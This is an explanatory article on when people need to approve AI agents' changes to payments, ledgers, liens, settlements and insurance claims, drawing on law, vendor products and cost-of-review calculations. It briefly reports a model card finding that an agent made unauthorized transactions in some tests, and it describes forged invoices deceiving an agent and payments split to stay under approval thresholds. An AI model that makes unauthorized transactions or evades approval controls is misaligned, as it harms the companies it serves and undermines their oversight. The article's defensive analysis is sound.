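# Human approval of AI agents' changes to financial and legal records

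## What happens when an AI agent changes a financial or legal record?

An AI agent is a software system that uses a language model to plan a series of steps and carries them out through other software, such as an email account, an accounting package or a bank's payment portal. A chatbot, by contrast, only produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An action that creates, alters, releases or deletes a record is called a *write*, as opposed to a *read*, which leaves the record unchanged.

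For decades, software has changed financial records without supervision by reordering stock, trading shares and sending recurring payments. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, say that newer systems differ in the range of things they might do. An engineer could in principle list every response of an older program, even if the list was too long to test. No such list exists for a system that runs on a language model, so a company cannot tell in advance, by inspecting its AI agent, what the agent will do with an unusual invoice. This is a large part of the case for requiring a person to approve some changes before they are made.

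### One invoice, four stages

Suppose a packaging supplier emails a manufacturer an invoice for $8,400, and the manufacturer has given its accounts payable work to an AI agent.

The agent first reads the invoice, finds the matching purchase order and delivery record, and looks up the supplier's bank account. This changes nothing in the company's records, but a mistake here, such as accepting a forged invoice as genuine, will carry through to every later step. The agent then drafts a payment with a payee, an account number, an amount and a date. The draft sits in the agent's own workspace, and anyone can discard it without consequence.

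Staging puts the proposal into the system that will carry it out. The agent enters the $8,400 in the company's payment software, usually in a batch with other payments. This is already a write, because a new record exists where other people will see it, but the bank has no instruction yet. Payment products mark this stage with a status. In software from Coupa, a company that sells purchasing and payment systems, a submitted batch moves to "Pending Approval" and a rejected one returns to "Draft", according to the consultancy Sikich. Oracle's competing software likewise does not submit a batch for processing until someone approves it, according to its guide *Approving Payment Batches*.

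The last stage is the *commit*, when a prepared write takes effect. For the invoice, this happens when the company releases the payment and the instruction goes to the bank.

A single invoice can involve more than one commit. Before anyone pays the supplier, the agent may post the invoice to the ledger as a debt the company owes. That entry takes effect immediately, even though no money moves. If the agent also updates the supplier's stored bank details, it determines where the $8,400 will go, perhaps weeks before the payment is released. A company that requires approval only for the release lets the agent make both earlier changes without approval.

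### Records that describe and records that have legal effect

Some records only describe a fact. An internal note that the supplier called about a late payment may be wrong, and may mislead the next person who opens the file. But the note doesn't change what the company owes, and a second note can correct it.

Other records change someone's legal position when they are made. Releasing a payment either discharges a debt or gives money to someone with no claim to it. A lien is a creditor's legal claim on property as security for a debt, and a termination statement is the public filing that ends notice of that claim. Once the creditor has authorized a termination statement and the filing office has accepted it, later lenders can treat the property as free of that creditor's claim. A person who signs a release gives up the right to sue over whatever it covers. Undoing any of these generally requires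 a court or the cooperation of someone outside the company.

The text of a record does not determine which kind it is, because a release has the same wording in a drafts folder as it does once signed. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for American states from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, defines an electronic signature as any sound, symbol or process that a person adopts with the intent to sign. The drafters' comments treat a click on "I agree" as a signature, so an AI agent with access to that button can turn a draft into a commit with one click.

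Ledger entries fall between the two kinds. The ledger doesn't determine whether the manufacturer owes the supplier $8,400, but payments, tax returns and reports to lenders are all based on the entry.

### Whom the agent's act binds

The word "agent" is misleading here, because in law an agent is a person who acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control, and both must consent to the relationship. Software cannot consent, so Desai and Riedl conclude that agency law provides no basis for the relationship between an AI agent and its user. The law also cannot discipline software as it disciplines people. A human agent who exceeds the principal's instructions may be personally liable for the deal or lose pay, and the fear of this deters many agents from doing so. An AI agent has no money to lose, so when it goes wrong, the loss has to fall on the company that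 deployed it, the firm that built it or the other party to the deal.

American statutes mostly treat software as a tool and, by default, attribute its actions to the deployer. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, drafted by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, defines an "electronic agent" in section 2(6) as a program or other automated means that initiates an action or responds to records without review by an individual. The official comment adds that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for what it produces. Section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act, which according to the comment includes the acts of the person's electronic agent. In the comment's examples, a purchase order is attributed to a person whether that person types it, an authorized employee types it in the person's name, or the person's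 computer issues it when stock runs low. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract between their users even if no human knew of the terms.

The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly provides that a contract does not fail merely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) notes that this wording leaves courts some room to decide when attribution is appropriate. The state Act applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, and it leaves wire transfers and lien filings to separate rules in the states' commercial codes.

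Section 10 of the Act, which covers changes and errors in records that pass between the parties, gives a deployer limited protection against mistakes. An individual who types 1,000 instead of 100 while ordering from another party's electronic agent may undo the order if the software gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must give prompt notice, return or destroy the goods as reasonably instructed, and have taken no benefit from them. This right does not cover errors made by the electronic agent itself. For those, the outcome depends first on whether the parties had agreed on a security procedure for catching errors. If they had and only one party followed it, that party can escape an error that the other would have caught by following it too. Otherwise, the contract and the ordinary law of mistake govern. A company whose own AI agent orders 1,000 units instead of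 100 therefore has no automatic right under the Act to cancel.

The comments to section 10 also recommend a "confirmation screen" that lets the individual check an order before it goes through. This early safeguard resembles today's approval steps, but it protects the customer rather than the company that runs the software.

The 1999 statute may not fit a system built on a language model well, because its drafters assumed software that worked within preset programming. But they also foresaw machines that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts to read the definition accordingly. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told prospective investors in a November 2026 registration statement that it is unclear when an AI agent's actions bind the user or the business deploying it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) quotes the filing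 as evidence of a gap in the law. Such disclosures lean towards doubt because companies write them to warn of everything that might go wrong. Still, the filing identifies a real risk for developers, since Anthropic also warned that it could face claims over an agent that a customer had configured and supervised.

The decisions so far have gone against companies that deploy automated systems. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for a discount its chatbot had wrongly promised, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore court held a company to trades its software had made, whether or not any human had foreseen them. Blycha and colleagues note a dissent in that case, which argued that the more freely a system behaves, the harder it is to attribute its programmer's intention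 to it. Since January 1, 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025). They can still contest causation and foreseeability. These rulings and the statute don't make every act of an AI agent binding, but a company that deploys one should expect to be held responsible for what it does.

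### Actual authority

Attributing the act to a company doesn't establish whether anyone in the company had the right to order it. Lawyers call that right *actual authority*, which is the power to take actions that a principal has expressly or implicitly approved, as the agent reasonably understands that approval when acting.

Desai and Riedl illustrate implied authority with an assistant whose employer hands over an urgent document at 3 p.m. The document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and the employer picks up the phone before the assistant can ask how to send it. The assistant pays $150 for a courier, though other services cost $100 and $75. The assistant probably had authority to do so, because a reasonable person in that position could have believed the employer would agree. *Apparent authority*, by contrast, arises when the principal's own words or conduct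 lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has permission, even if the agent has none.

The test for actual authority depends on what the agent could reasonably have believed, which is hard to apply to software. In practice the inquiry shifts to what the company did. Baker McKenzie lists the permissions, credentials, instructions and system access that the company gave the AI agent, and how it presented the agent to others. No instructions cover every case. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, by the law firm Goodwin, describes a hypothetical AI agent that books a flight matching all of the traveler's stated preferences, but with a one-hour connection in which the traveler must clear customs and recheck bags. The traveler could dispute having authorized that ticket. Goodwin expects such disputes between users and the platforms that run their agents to depend on the facts of each case,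 including what the user said and what records survive. If a person with the authority to accept the exact transaction reviews and accepts it before it is committed, there is much less to dispute.

### Approval steps in present use

An *approval step* is a point at which an AI agent must stop until an authorized person accepts or refuses a proposed change. The *approver* is the person whose acceptance authorizes the change. An approver needs more than access to the software. According to Oracle's *Approving, Rejecting, or Editing Payment Batches*, only people the company has designated can act on a pending batch, and a first approval may only send the batch to someone more senior.

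*Dual control* is an older and stricter rule that requires one person to prepare a transaction and a different person to release it. AI agents make the rule easy to break without noticing. If a clerk tells an AI agent to build a payment batch and then releases the batch, two parties appear to have been involved, but only one person took part.

Coupa's payment agent is a recent example of an AI agent that stops before the commit. Coupa (2026) reported that the agent "autonomously ran" 14 batches containing 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in its first five weeks in production. The agent prepared the batches, but according to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*, a human or a separate system still had to approve the release. If a separate system releases a batch, no person has approved it, so there is no approval step in the sense above. Coupa did not specify in its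 announcement who or what released these payments.

An average batch contains about 170 payments of roughly $8,400 each, so an approver who accepts one batch would send out about $1.4 million. Coupa, the seller, put the cost at about $27 in AI credits and reported that one customer saved $2,000 of staff time in a week. The same release introduced another agent that approves or rejects invoices by checking their attachments against the invoice record. The person approving a batch of payments may therefore be relying on invoice approvals made by an agent.

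The insurer Allianz has kept human approval for much smaller sums. Its Project Nemo, which began in Australia in July 2025, handles claims for food that spoils during storms and other natural catastrophes. Claims are limited to 500 Australian dollars each, according to Coverager's *Allianz introduces agentic AI to speed up food spoilage claims*. Seven AI agents check the policy, verify the weather, screen for fraud and calculate the payout, among other tasks. A human then makes the final payout decision, according to Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing*, and claims that used to take days now take hours. Allianz has described the human role more loosely for the motor and health claims agents it is developing with Anthropic, with employees taking over "especially in sensitive or very complex cases".

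## What makes a record sensitive enough to need a person's approval?

Allianz has a person decide claims of 500 Australian dollars or less, while it is unclear from Coupa's announcement whether any person released payment batches averaging about $1.4 million. Companies evidently consider more than the amount of money, and they should, because a dollar figure alone cannot capture everything that makes a record sensitive. A record is *sensitive* if changing it wrongly could cause loss or alter someone's rights in a way that is hard to undo, or if the law allows only a particular person to change it.

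### Seven criteria

A record's sensitivity depends first on whether anyone can undo a change to it. An accountant who posts a wrong journal entry (an entry in the company's ledger) can cancel it alone with a second entry. A company that has paid a stranger needs the stranger's or a bank's cooperation to recover the money. A creditor that releases the wrong lien can file again, but a lender who advanced money in the meantime may now have priority. Someone also has to notice the error in time, since a fraudster who has had the money for a month has probably moved it.

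Whether a record needs a person's approval also depends on who bears the loss from an error. A company that wrongly pays $8,400 loses its own money, so it has a strong reason to prevent a repeat. An insurer that wrongly denies a claim has less reason to do so, because it keeps the money and the claimant bears the loss.

The loss from a wrong change can be much larger or smaller than the amount on the record. Changing a supplier's bank details moves no money, but it sends every later payment to the new account until somebody complains. A creditor that wrongly releases a lien securing $1.5 million loses that sum only if the borrower defaults and has nothing else to pay with.

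Some changes affect the rights of people outside the company, such as a borrower trying to sell a house or a later lender searching the public filings. For other changes, the law or a contract gives the decision to a particular person. A client decides whether to settle a lawsuit, a creditor must authorize the release of its own lien, and a company's agreement with its bank may name the people who can send a wire. An AI agent needs that person's approval however accurate it is, even to accept an excellent settlement offer.

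A deadline can be a reason for or against pausing for approval. If a settlement offer expires at 5 p.m., an approval that arrives at 6 p.m. is useless. But some changes set a deadline for someone else, as when a denial letter begins the period in which a claimant may appeal, and those deserve more care beforehand.

The last criterion is whether the change erases history. An accountant who overwrites an entry, instead of leaving it visible and adding a second one to correct it, leaves no sign that the entry changed, so any error is hard to find. Overwriting is therefore riskier than adding, even when the new content is the same.

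The table applies the criteria to eight common changes.

| Change | Can anyone undo it? | Who bears the loss? | What sets the size of the loss? | Outsiders' rights | Reserved to someone? | Deadline | Erases history? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor payment | Only with help from the payee or a bank | The paying company | The amount paid | Seldom affected | Often, by company rules or a bank agreement | Due date | No |
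| Change of payee bank details | Yes, until the next payment goes out | The company, or a vendor left unpaid | All payments until someone notices | The vendor's right to payment | Usually by company rules | Seldom | Yes, if the software overwrites the old details |
| Journal entry | Yes, until others rely on the accounts | The company, its lenders and investors | The effect on reported figures | Indirectly affected | Usually by company rules | Close of the accounting period | Only if someone edits the original |
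| Settlement acceptance | Rarely | The client | The value of the claim given up | Both sides' rights change | Yes, to the client | Expiry of the offer | No |
| Lien release | Only in part, once others rely on it | The creditor | The value of the security | Borrower and later lenders | Yes, to the creditor | Sometimes, after the borrower repays | No, but it ends public notice |
| Claim payment | With difficulty, from the claimant | The insurer | The amount paid | Claimant usually benefits | Usually by the insurer's own limits | Often | No |
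| Claim denial | Yes on paper, but not the harm done meanwhile | The claimant | The claim, plus the harm of going without it | Claimant loses | Depends on the place and the type of insurance | Often, for the reply and any appeal | No |
| Case note | Yes | Usually nobody | Small, unless someone relies on it | Seldom affected | Seldom | Only if the note records one | Only if it replaces an older note |

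A control that applies only to outgoing money would miss two of the most dangerous actions, changing bank details and denying a claim. Settlement acceptances and lien releases are easy to classify as sensitive because they meet nearly every criterion.

A journal entry is harder to classify because it becomes more sensitive over time. An accountant can easily reverse it on the day an AI agent posts it, but three months later a bank may have made a loan based on accounts that included it. Even a case note that looks harmless can be sensitive. If it gives June 30 as the last day to file a lawsuit when the real date is May 30, the client may lose the case. But a law firm that required approval for every note would waste its lawyers' time.

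### Weighing a review against its cost

Most of these criteria can go into one estimate. Let p be the chance that a proposed change is wrong, L the loss if it is, and r the share of that loss the company could recover. Without a review, the company expects to lose p·L·(1−r) on each change. Reviewers catch only a share of the errors, d, so a review prevents an average loss of d·p·L·(1−r). The company should ask for approval when that figure exceeds the cost of the review, including the reviewer's time and the harm from delays and from rejecting correct changes.

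The following examples use invented figures and assume that reviewers catch half of all errors (d = 0.5). For a $200 refund with a 1 percent chance of error and half the money recoverable, a review is worth 0.5 × 0.01 × $200 × 0.5, or 50 cents. For a $20,000 payment with the same error rate and recoverable share, it is worth $50. For the release of a lien securing $1.5 million, with nothing recoverable, a review is worth $750 even if the agent errs only once in a thousand releases.

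If a review costs $10, about ten minutes of a clerk's time, the refund should go through without one and the other two changes should wait for approval. Under the same assumptions, the threshold for reviewing an ordinary payment is $4,000, or $10 ÷ (0.5 × 0.01 × 0.5). The packaging supplier's $8,400 invoice is above that threshold, and reviewing it is worth $21.

Nobody knows p or d precisely, but rough estimates are often enough. If the agent gets one refund in ten wrong instead of one in a hundred, the review is still worth only $5. If it gets one lien release in ten thousand wrong, the review is worth $75. The decision about the $20,000 payment depends more on the error rate. If that rate is 0.1 percent, the value of the review falls from $50 to $5, and the review is no longer worthwhile. A company therefore learns most by measuring error rates for payments in this middle range.

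Delay can also make a review cost more than it is worth. If the supplier offers a 2 percent discount for paying by today and the approver is away until tomorrow, waiting costs $400 on a $20,000 payment, eight times what the review is worth. It usually makes sense to find a second approver.

The calculation also depends on how carefully people review. Coupa's average batch held about 170 payments of roughly $8,400 each. Under the invented terms above, errors in such a batch would cost about $7,140. Having a clerk check every payment at $10 each costs $1,700 and prevents half of that loss, or $3,570. Having a manager look over the batch total for ten minutes costs $10 and, if it catches one error in twenty, prevents $357. Both reviews save more than they cost, so the company also has to compare ways of reviewing, or the rule can justify a cursory approval where a careful one would save far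 more.

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a paper on AI agents in software development, gives a more general formula of this kind. It ranks plans by expected value minus computing cost, expected loss from failure and expected human attention, with each of these three multiplied by a weight that the organization chooses. Mandatory security and policy constraints are kept out of the sum, so a plan must meet them however much it saves elsewhere. The approval rule also needs mandatory constraints that apply regardless of the calculation.

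### Where the calculation breaks down

A record most clearly needs a person's approval when it involves an act that the law reserves to someone. Suppose a client could settle a small dispute for $600, and an AI agent judges such offers correctly 99.9 percent of the time. The formula values a review at 30 cents, but the lawyer still needs the client's consent. The p in the formula covers mistakes about what a record should say, not missing authorization.

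The rule also works badly when the loss falls on people outside the company. Suppose an insurer's AI agent wrongly denies a homeowner's $9,000 claim for a damaged roof. If L counts only the insurer's losses, it is zero or even negative, because the insurer has saved $9,000, and the rule would never require a review. If L includes the claimant's loss, the review is worth $90, assuming a 2 percent chance of error and nothing recovered. But the insurer has to choose to count that loss, and it still has no figure for what a family suffers while waiting under a leaking roof. A company that sets its own approval thresholds will tend to protect itself first, which is a good argument for having someone else set the thresholds for claim denials.

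An AI agent that misreads a refund policy may repeat the mistake across 5,000 refunds of $200 each. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the agent has misread the policy and that every refund is therefore wrong, with an unrecoverable loss of $500,000. A person who checks the agent's reading of the policy before the first refund, and has an even chance of spotting the mistake, prevents an expected loss of $2,500. Reviewing a single refund prevents an expected loss of only 50 cents, which doesn't justify the review. The total at risk is the same in both calculations, but one review of the agent's reading covers the shared cause of all 5,000 errors. A person should therefore approve changes to templates, standing instructions and suppliers' bank details, because a single change to any of these determines many later ones.

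Splitting a payment is a more direct way around a threshold. A $20,000 payment with an expected loss of $50 needs approval because review costs only $10. If the same amount is split into six payments of about $3,333, each has an expected loss of $8.33, so all six go out without approval. This can happen by accident if a supplier sends six invoices, but a dishonest supplier or employee who knows the threshold can split payments deliberately.

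The usual remedy is a running total. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a governance proposal for military AI agents, describes an "irreversibility budget". Each action gets a score from 0 (fully reversible, such as a database query) to 1 (fully irreversible, such as transmitting a weapons release authorization). The agent's software adds up the scores, and when the total reaches the commander's limit, the agent must pause until a person authorizes it again. Because no single action can score more than 1, however large, a finance department would do better to add up dollars. A limit of $4,000 per supplier per week would stop the second of the six payments.

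Finally, the rule assumes that errors are accidental. A fraudster who forges an invoice picks a large amount and makes the document look ordinary, so p is highest where L is high and nothing in the record looks wrong. An average error rate from thousands of honest invoices is therefore little help against a fraudster who has studied them.

### Published escalation rules

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives a simpler rule for when an agent must stop and escalate to a person. The agent escalates if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, if the action belongs to a set of irreversible actions, or if the cost exceeds what the agent may spend on its own. It must therefore stop before an irreversible action even when its estimated chance of success is high and the cost is low.

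The rule works well for the lien release, which anyone would list as irreversible, but less well for payments. Roitman's examples of irreversible actions include making purchases. If payments also count as irreversible, every payment needs approval and the spending limit has no effect on them; if they don't, the limit alone determines which payments need approval. This rule treats reversibility as yes or no, whereas r in the expected-loss rule can also take values in between.

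All three tests miss the change of bank details. It costs nothing, anyone can type the old number back in, and an agent that has accepted a forged letter from the supplier is confident that the change is correct. The tests can also miss a claim denial, because it costs the insurer nothing and a handler can reopen the file. A company that adopts the rule should judge irreversibility by what will happen before anyone notices the change, not by whether the software can undo it.

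Roitman also argues that confidence thresholds should rise with the stakes, because proceeding wrongly in healthcare, finance or law does much more harm than asking unnecessarily. The suggested minimum chance of success is 0.9 for a medical agent and 0.5 for one that summarizes content. For large transactions, even 0.9 is far too low. On the invented figures above, a $20,000 payment should skip a $10 review only if it has more than a 99.8 percent chance of being correct. For the $1.5 million lien release, the threshold is about 99.999 percent. An agent's estimate of its own reliability is unlikely to be accurate to that many digits, which is a practical reason to put such acts on a list of those that need approval instead of relying on the estimate.

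Another approach is to define levels of authority. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) distinguishes four: assist, recommend, act with approval, and act autonomously. A table applies them to wealth management, anti-money-laundering compliance, credit, trading and settlement between agents. In credit, for example, an agent that assists retrieves an applicant's data, and one that recommends suggests terms. An agent that acts with approval issues terms that a person has accepted, and one that acts autonomously approves, denies or prices the loan itself. The same model could do all four jobs, so the level reflects what the company has permitted more than what the technology can do.

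Han argues that the more authority an agent has, the more evidence the company must keep to explain and reconstruct its decisions later, but does not use the levels to decide which changes need approval. In an experiment with real credit applications, a routine model update moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the approval threshold. An auditor with only the updated model could not reproduce or explain the original denial. The result extends the criterion about erasing history, because a company can preserve every record and still be unable to show how an agent reached a decision. It also affects the expected-loss rule, since an error rate measured before an update may not hold after it. Han would require renewed authorization whenever the model, the arrangement of agents or the retained evidence materially changes.

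### What AI developers require

Companies that build on commercial models also have to follow the developers' terms, some of which require human involvement. OpenAI introduced an early requirement of this kind in January 2025 for Operator, an AI agent that used a web browser on its user's behalf. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* classified actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse the result. Operator had to seek explicit confirmation before actions such as making financial transactions, sending emails and deleting calendar events. OpenAI barred it from buying or selling stocks. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) extended the ban on automated trading to Operator's successor and told users not to automate credit or insurance decisions without human involvement.

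The current rule is broader. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The rule covers decisions, transactions and submissions that seriously affect someone's safety, legal rights, access to essential services or other important interests. The sensitive areas include financial activities, credit, insurance and law. The rule plainly covers an agent that denies claims. It is less clear whether it covers an $8,400 payment from one company to another, because the test refers to effects on a person. OpenAI doesn't specify who must do the review, though it separately requires a licensed professional to be involved in tools that give others advice for which the law requires a license.

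Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, effective November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, is more specific about the reviewer. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" high-risk recommendations before anyone acts on them. The reviewer must have the authority to change them and, if the law requires one for the work, a license. The high-risk areas include legal advice to an individual, personal investment and tax advice, credit decisions, and determining the outcome of an insurance claim. Anthropic's earlier *Usage policy update* limited these requirements to consumer-facing outputs. They now depend on whom the advice or decision concerns rather than who receives the output, so an insurer's internal claims tool is covered even if no claimant ever sees it.

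Where the law permits, Anthropic allows an insurer to pay a claim without human review if the decision is wholly favorable to the claimant. OpenAI has no such exception. Under Anthropic's rule, an agent could pay a $10,000 claim in full on its own, but would need a reviewer to pay only $9,500. An insurer concerned only with its own money would instead review the larger payment. The exception makes sense as protection for the claimant, but it leaves the insurer to guard against overpayment and fraud itself, as Allianz does by having a human make the payout decision.

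Anthropic's high-risk rules don't require a person's involvement for much of what the table above lists. They exclude business operations that don't advise or decide about a specific individual, so they generally don't cover an agent that pays a corporate supplier, changes the supplier's bank details or posts a journal entry. They also generally don't cover an agent that carries out a decision a person has already made. Anthropic wrote these rules to protect other people, so a company can't rely on them to protect its own bank account.

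Developers also train models to ask for approval. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a confirmation policy, a set of instructions telling the agent when to pause for the user's approval, for example before a purchase or certain messages. Even with the policy in place, Astra made unauthorized transactions in 4.3 percent of tests designed to provoke them. Another limitation is that the user giving approval may be a clerk with no authority to release payments. For its always-on agents, called dots, OpenAI wrote a separate confirmation policy and tested a second model that reviews proposed actions, including spending money without sufficient approval. A second model does not count as an approver, however accurate it is.

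### Fixed categories or judgment by effect

When setting its rules, a company can either list the kinds of change that always need a person's approval or judge each change by its likely effect.

Lists are predictable. An employee knows in advance that a lien release will wait, an auditor can check whether it did, and nobody has to estimate p. Lists also match the way the law assigns authority, since a client's right to decide on a settlement doesn't depend on the amount. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical account, treats such boundaries as oversight that people exercise before the agent starts work, along with triggers for handing control back, such as uncertainty, novelty or high stakes. It adds that a boundary is only a statement of intent unless some mechanism can make the agent comply.

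*From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (National Law Review, 2026), an article by the legal software company Filevine, sorts law firms' tasks by traffic-light color. Final settlement negotiations are red, meaning an agent may not conduct them on its own. Drafting a demand letter is yellow, meaning the agent proposes and a lawyer decides. Sorting new inquiries is green. The article also recommends that no agent send an email to a client, opposing counsel or a court until a person clicks to release it.

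The green category shows how a list can fail. If an agent doing intake files an inquiry in the wrong folder, and the sender's time to sue runs out on Friday, the mistake can do more harm than a badly drafted letter that a lawyer was going to read anyway. Yet the article calls intake low-stakes because it involves no legal judgment. Lists can also require approval too often. A rule that every payment needs approval treats a $40 refund like a $400,000 wire, and an approver who sees hundreds of trivial requests may stop reading them. Desai and Riedl point out that no one can list everything an AI agent might do, so some harmful changes won't be on any list.

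Judging each change by its effect avoids these problems in principle, but someone or something has to make the judgment. If the agent does, the misunderstanding that produced a wrong change will often make the change look safe. For example, an agent deceived by a forged letter sees a routine update. Discussing how to check agents' work, Roitman warns, "Never let the generating model judge its own output". Judging by effect also invites argument, because a manager in a hurry can easily find a reason to call a payment low-risk.

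Software outside the model can combine the two methods without relying on the agent's opinion of its own work. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, by Raghav, Pandi and colleagues at SuperAgentX AI (2026), proposes a policy engine that receives every request an agent makes in a standard form, which includes who is asking, the action they want, the record it affects and the surrounding context. The engine returns a decision and any obligations attached to it, which can include a person's approval. For a change of bank details, the type of action alone could trigger approval. For a payment, the engine could use context such as the amount, the week's total to the same supplier and whether the supplier's account number changed last month.

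In such a system, an estimate of a change's effect should be able to add an approval requirement but not remove one. A settlement should need the client's consent however small the estimated loss, and a payment that the list would have allowed should wait for approval if the amount is unusual or the account has recently changed. This approach tends to produce too many requests at first. The company can raise its dollar thresholds as it learns how often its agent is wrong, though by Han's reasoning it should revisit them each time the developer updates the model.

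## Who should approve a payment or an entry in a company's books?

Finance departments have long held that nobody should control a payment from start to finish, so they divide the work into five duties. One employee adds the supplier and its bank account to the payment system. Another enters the supplier's invoice, and a manager who knows what the company ordered approves it. A fourth person releases the funds, and a fifth reconciles the accounts by comparing the company's records with the bank statement and looking into anything that doesn't match.

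Few small companies have five people for this, so they focus on separating the duties that together would let one person steal. An employee who can both create payees and release funds can invent a supplier and pay it. One who releases funds and reconciles the accounts can pay a friend and then explain away the missing money. When different people hold these duties, a thief needs an accomplice, and someone else has a chance to catch an honest mistake.

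### One agent with all five duties

Software companies now sell AI agents that cover the whole payment process. Bacudo (2026), in *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations*, describes a suite called Digital Employee whose agents onboard vendors, process invoices, execute payouts and reconcile transactions. They ask for human input when a decision falls outside preset limits. Unless the customer adds its own approval rules, a payment within those limits could go from the supplier's first email to the reconciled ledger without anyone at the company looking at it. *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (PYMNTS, 2026) identifies this concentration of authority, rather than invented figures, as the biggest risk of finance agents.

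An AI agent has no friends to send money to, but the danger is that anyone who can deceive or instruct it gains control of all five duties at once. Suppose a fraudster emails the manufacturer an $8,400 invoice from an invented packaging company, with a forged delivery note attached. The agent accepts both documents, creates the payee, enters and approves the invoice, and releases the money. At the end of the month, it compares the ledger with the bank statement and finds no discrepancy, because the payment matches the ledger entry. Reconciliation can expose a payment that differs from the company's records, but it can't detect that the records themselves were false from the start.

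Giving each duty to a separate agent helps less than it seems to. If the agents run on the same model and read the same forged delivery note, whatever fools one may well fool the others. An administrator who can edit their instructions also controls them all. Separate agents are more useful when each has its own login and works from different evidence. For example, an agent that reconciles accounts could check payments against the warehouse's own delivery records without ever seeing the supplier's emails.

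The table shows a division of work that keeps people at the points where a mistake or fraud would otherwise go through unseen.

| Duty | What an AI agent can do | Who approves | What the approver should not also do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a payee or change its bank details | Collect documents and draft the record | A finance employee who has confirmed the account with the supplier | Release funds |
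| Enter an invoice | Read it and match it with the order and delivery | Nobody, if the records match | Not applicable |
| Approve an invoice | Point out differences in price or quantity | The manager whose budget pays for it | Create payees |
| Release funds | Build the payment batch | A person whom the company has authorized to instruct its bank | Create payees or reconcile accounts |
| Reconcile accounts | Match the bank statement with the ledger | An accountant who reviews unmatched items and a sample of the rest | Release funds |

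The person who sets the agent's limits is also an approver. Someone who raises the limit for automatic payments from $4,000 to $40,000 approves in advance every payment between those amounts. A senior finance officer should have to approve that change, so that the employee who runs the agent day to day can't make it alone.

The company also has to know that an approval came from the right person. AI AdValorem's *The AI Finance Desk* (2026) describes Aion Agent, which a business finance company launched in November. Someone with approval rights must sign in to Aion and accept each payment the agent prepares, and a "yes" typed in a chat doesn't count as approval. This is sensible because an agent can misread which question a "yes" answers, and anyone at an unlocked computer can type one. Signing in shows who approved the payment, but dual control still fails if the same person told the agent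 to prepare it.

### Changes to bank details

A change to a supplier's bank details needs its own approval, because the person who later releases the payment is unlikely to notice anything wrong. That person sees a familiar name and an expected amount, and few people know their suppliers' account numbers by heart. If a packaging supplier bills $8,400 a month and complains only after three invoices go unpaid, a fraudster who has redirected the payments already has $25,200.

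Before accepting a change to a supplier's bank account, the approver should call the supplier on a phone number that the company had before the request arrived. A number in the request itself may lead to the fraudster. An AI agent that can edit suppliers' contact details weakens this check, because a fraudster can ask it to update the phone number first and the bank account a month later. Phone numbers and email addresses therefore need protection too, at least when the company uses them to confirm payment instructions. The company can also have a person approve the first payment to any new account, whatever the amount.

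In the US, a bank that receives a wire transfer for a customer may generally rely on the account number alone, unless it knows that the name and number belong to different people. This rule is in section 4A-207 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of model commercial laws that the states have enacted. A payment addressed to the packaging supplier but carrying a fraudster's account number can therefore go to the fraudster without making the receiving bank liable.

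Most British banks check whether the payee's name matches the name on the account before a customer pays, and banks in the euro area have had to do so since October 2025. EU law lets business customers opt out of the check when they submit payments in batches. A company whose AI agent builds its batches has good reason to keep the check, and should send any mismatch to a person instead of letting the agent decide whether it matters.

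### Who bears the loss from an unauthorized wire

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs how a company and its own bank divide losses on business wires. All 50 states and the District of Columbia have adopted it in nearly identical form, according to Goodwin. A payment order binds the customer if the customer authorized it or if agency law makes it binding. This rule appears in both the Arizona Legislature's *47-4A202. Authorized and verified payment orders* and the New York State Senate's *Section 4-A-202. Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*.

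A payment order can also bind a customer who never authorized it. The bank and customer may agree on a security procedure for verifying orders, such as a password, a code from a physical device and dual control. The order then takes effect "whether or not authorized" if the procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank proves that it followed the procedure and acted in good faith. To decide whether the procedure was commercially reasonable, a court considers the customer's circumstances, including the usual size and frequency of its payments, and the alternatives the bank offered.

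A company that refuses dual control may have to bear the loss from a fraudulent payment. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), fraudsters had used an employee's login to wire $440,000 from a Missouri company's account. A federal appeals court left the loss with the company, which had declined the bank's offer of dual control. But following a procedure doesn't always protect the bank. In 2011, a federal court in Michigan held Comerica Bank liable for $560,000 that a business customer couldn't recover after a phishing attack. The bank had failed to recognize a series of fraudulent transfers totaling $1.9 million, and the court concluded that it had not acted in good faith.

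Under section 4A-203, a customer can avoid the loss from a fraudulent payment order even when the bank has done everything right. The customer must prove that the order did not come from anyone it had entrusted with payments, anyone who got into its payment systems, or anyone who obtained the security information from a source it controlled. A company that stores its bank credentials where an AI agent can use them will find this hard to prove if the fraudster got them from the agent.

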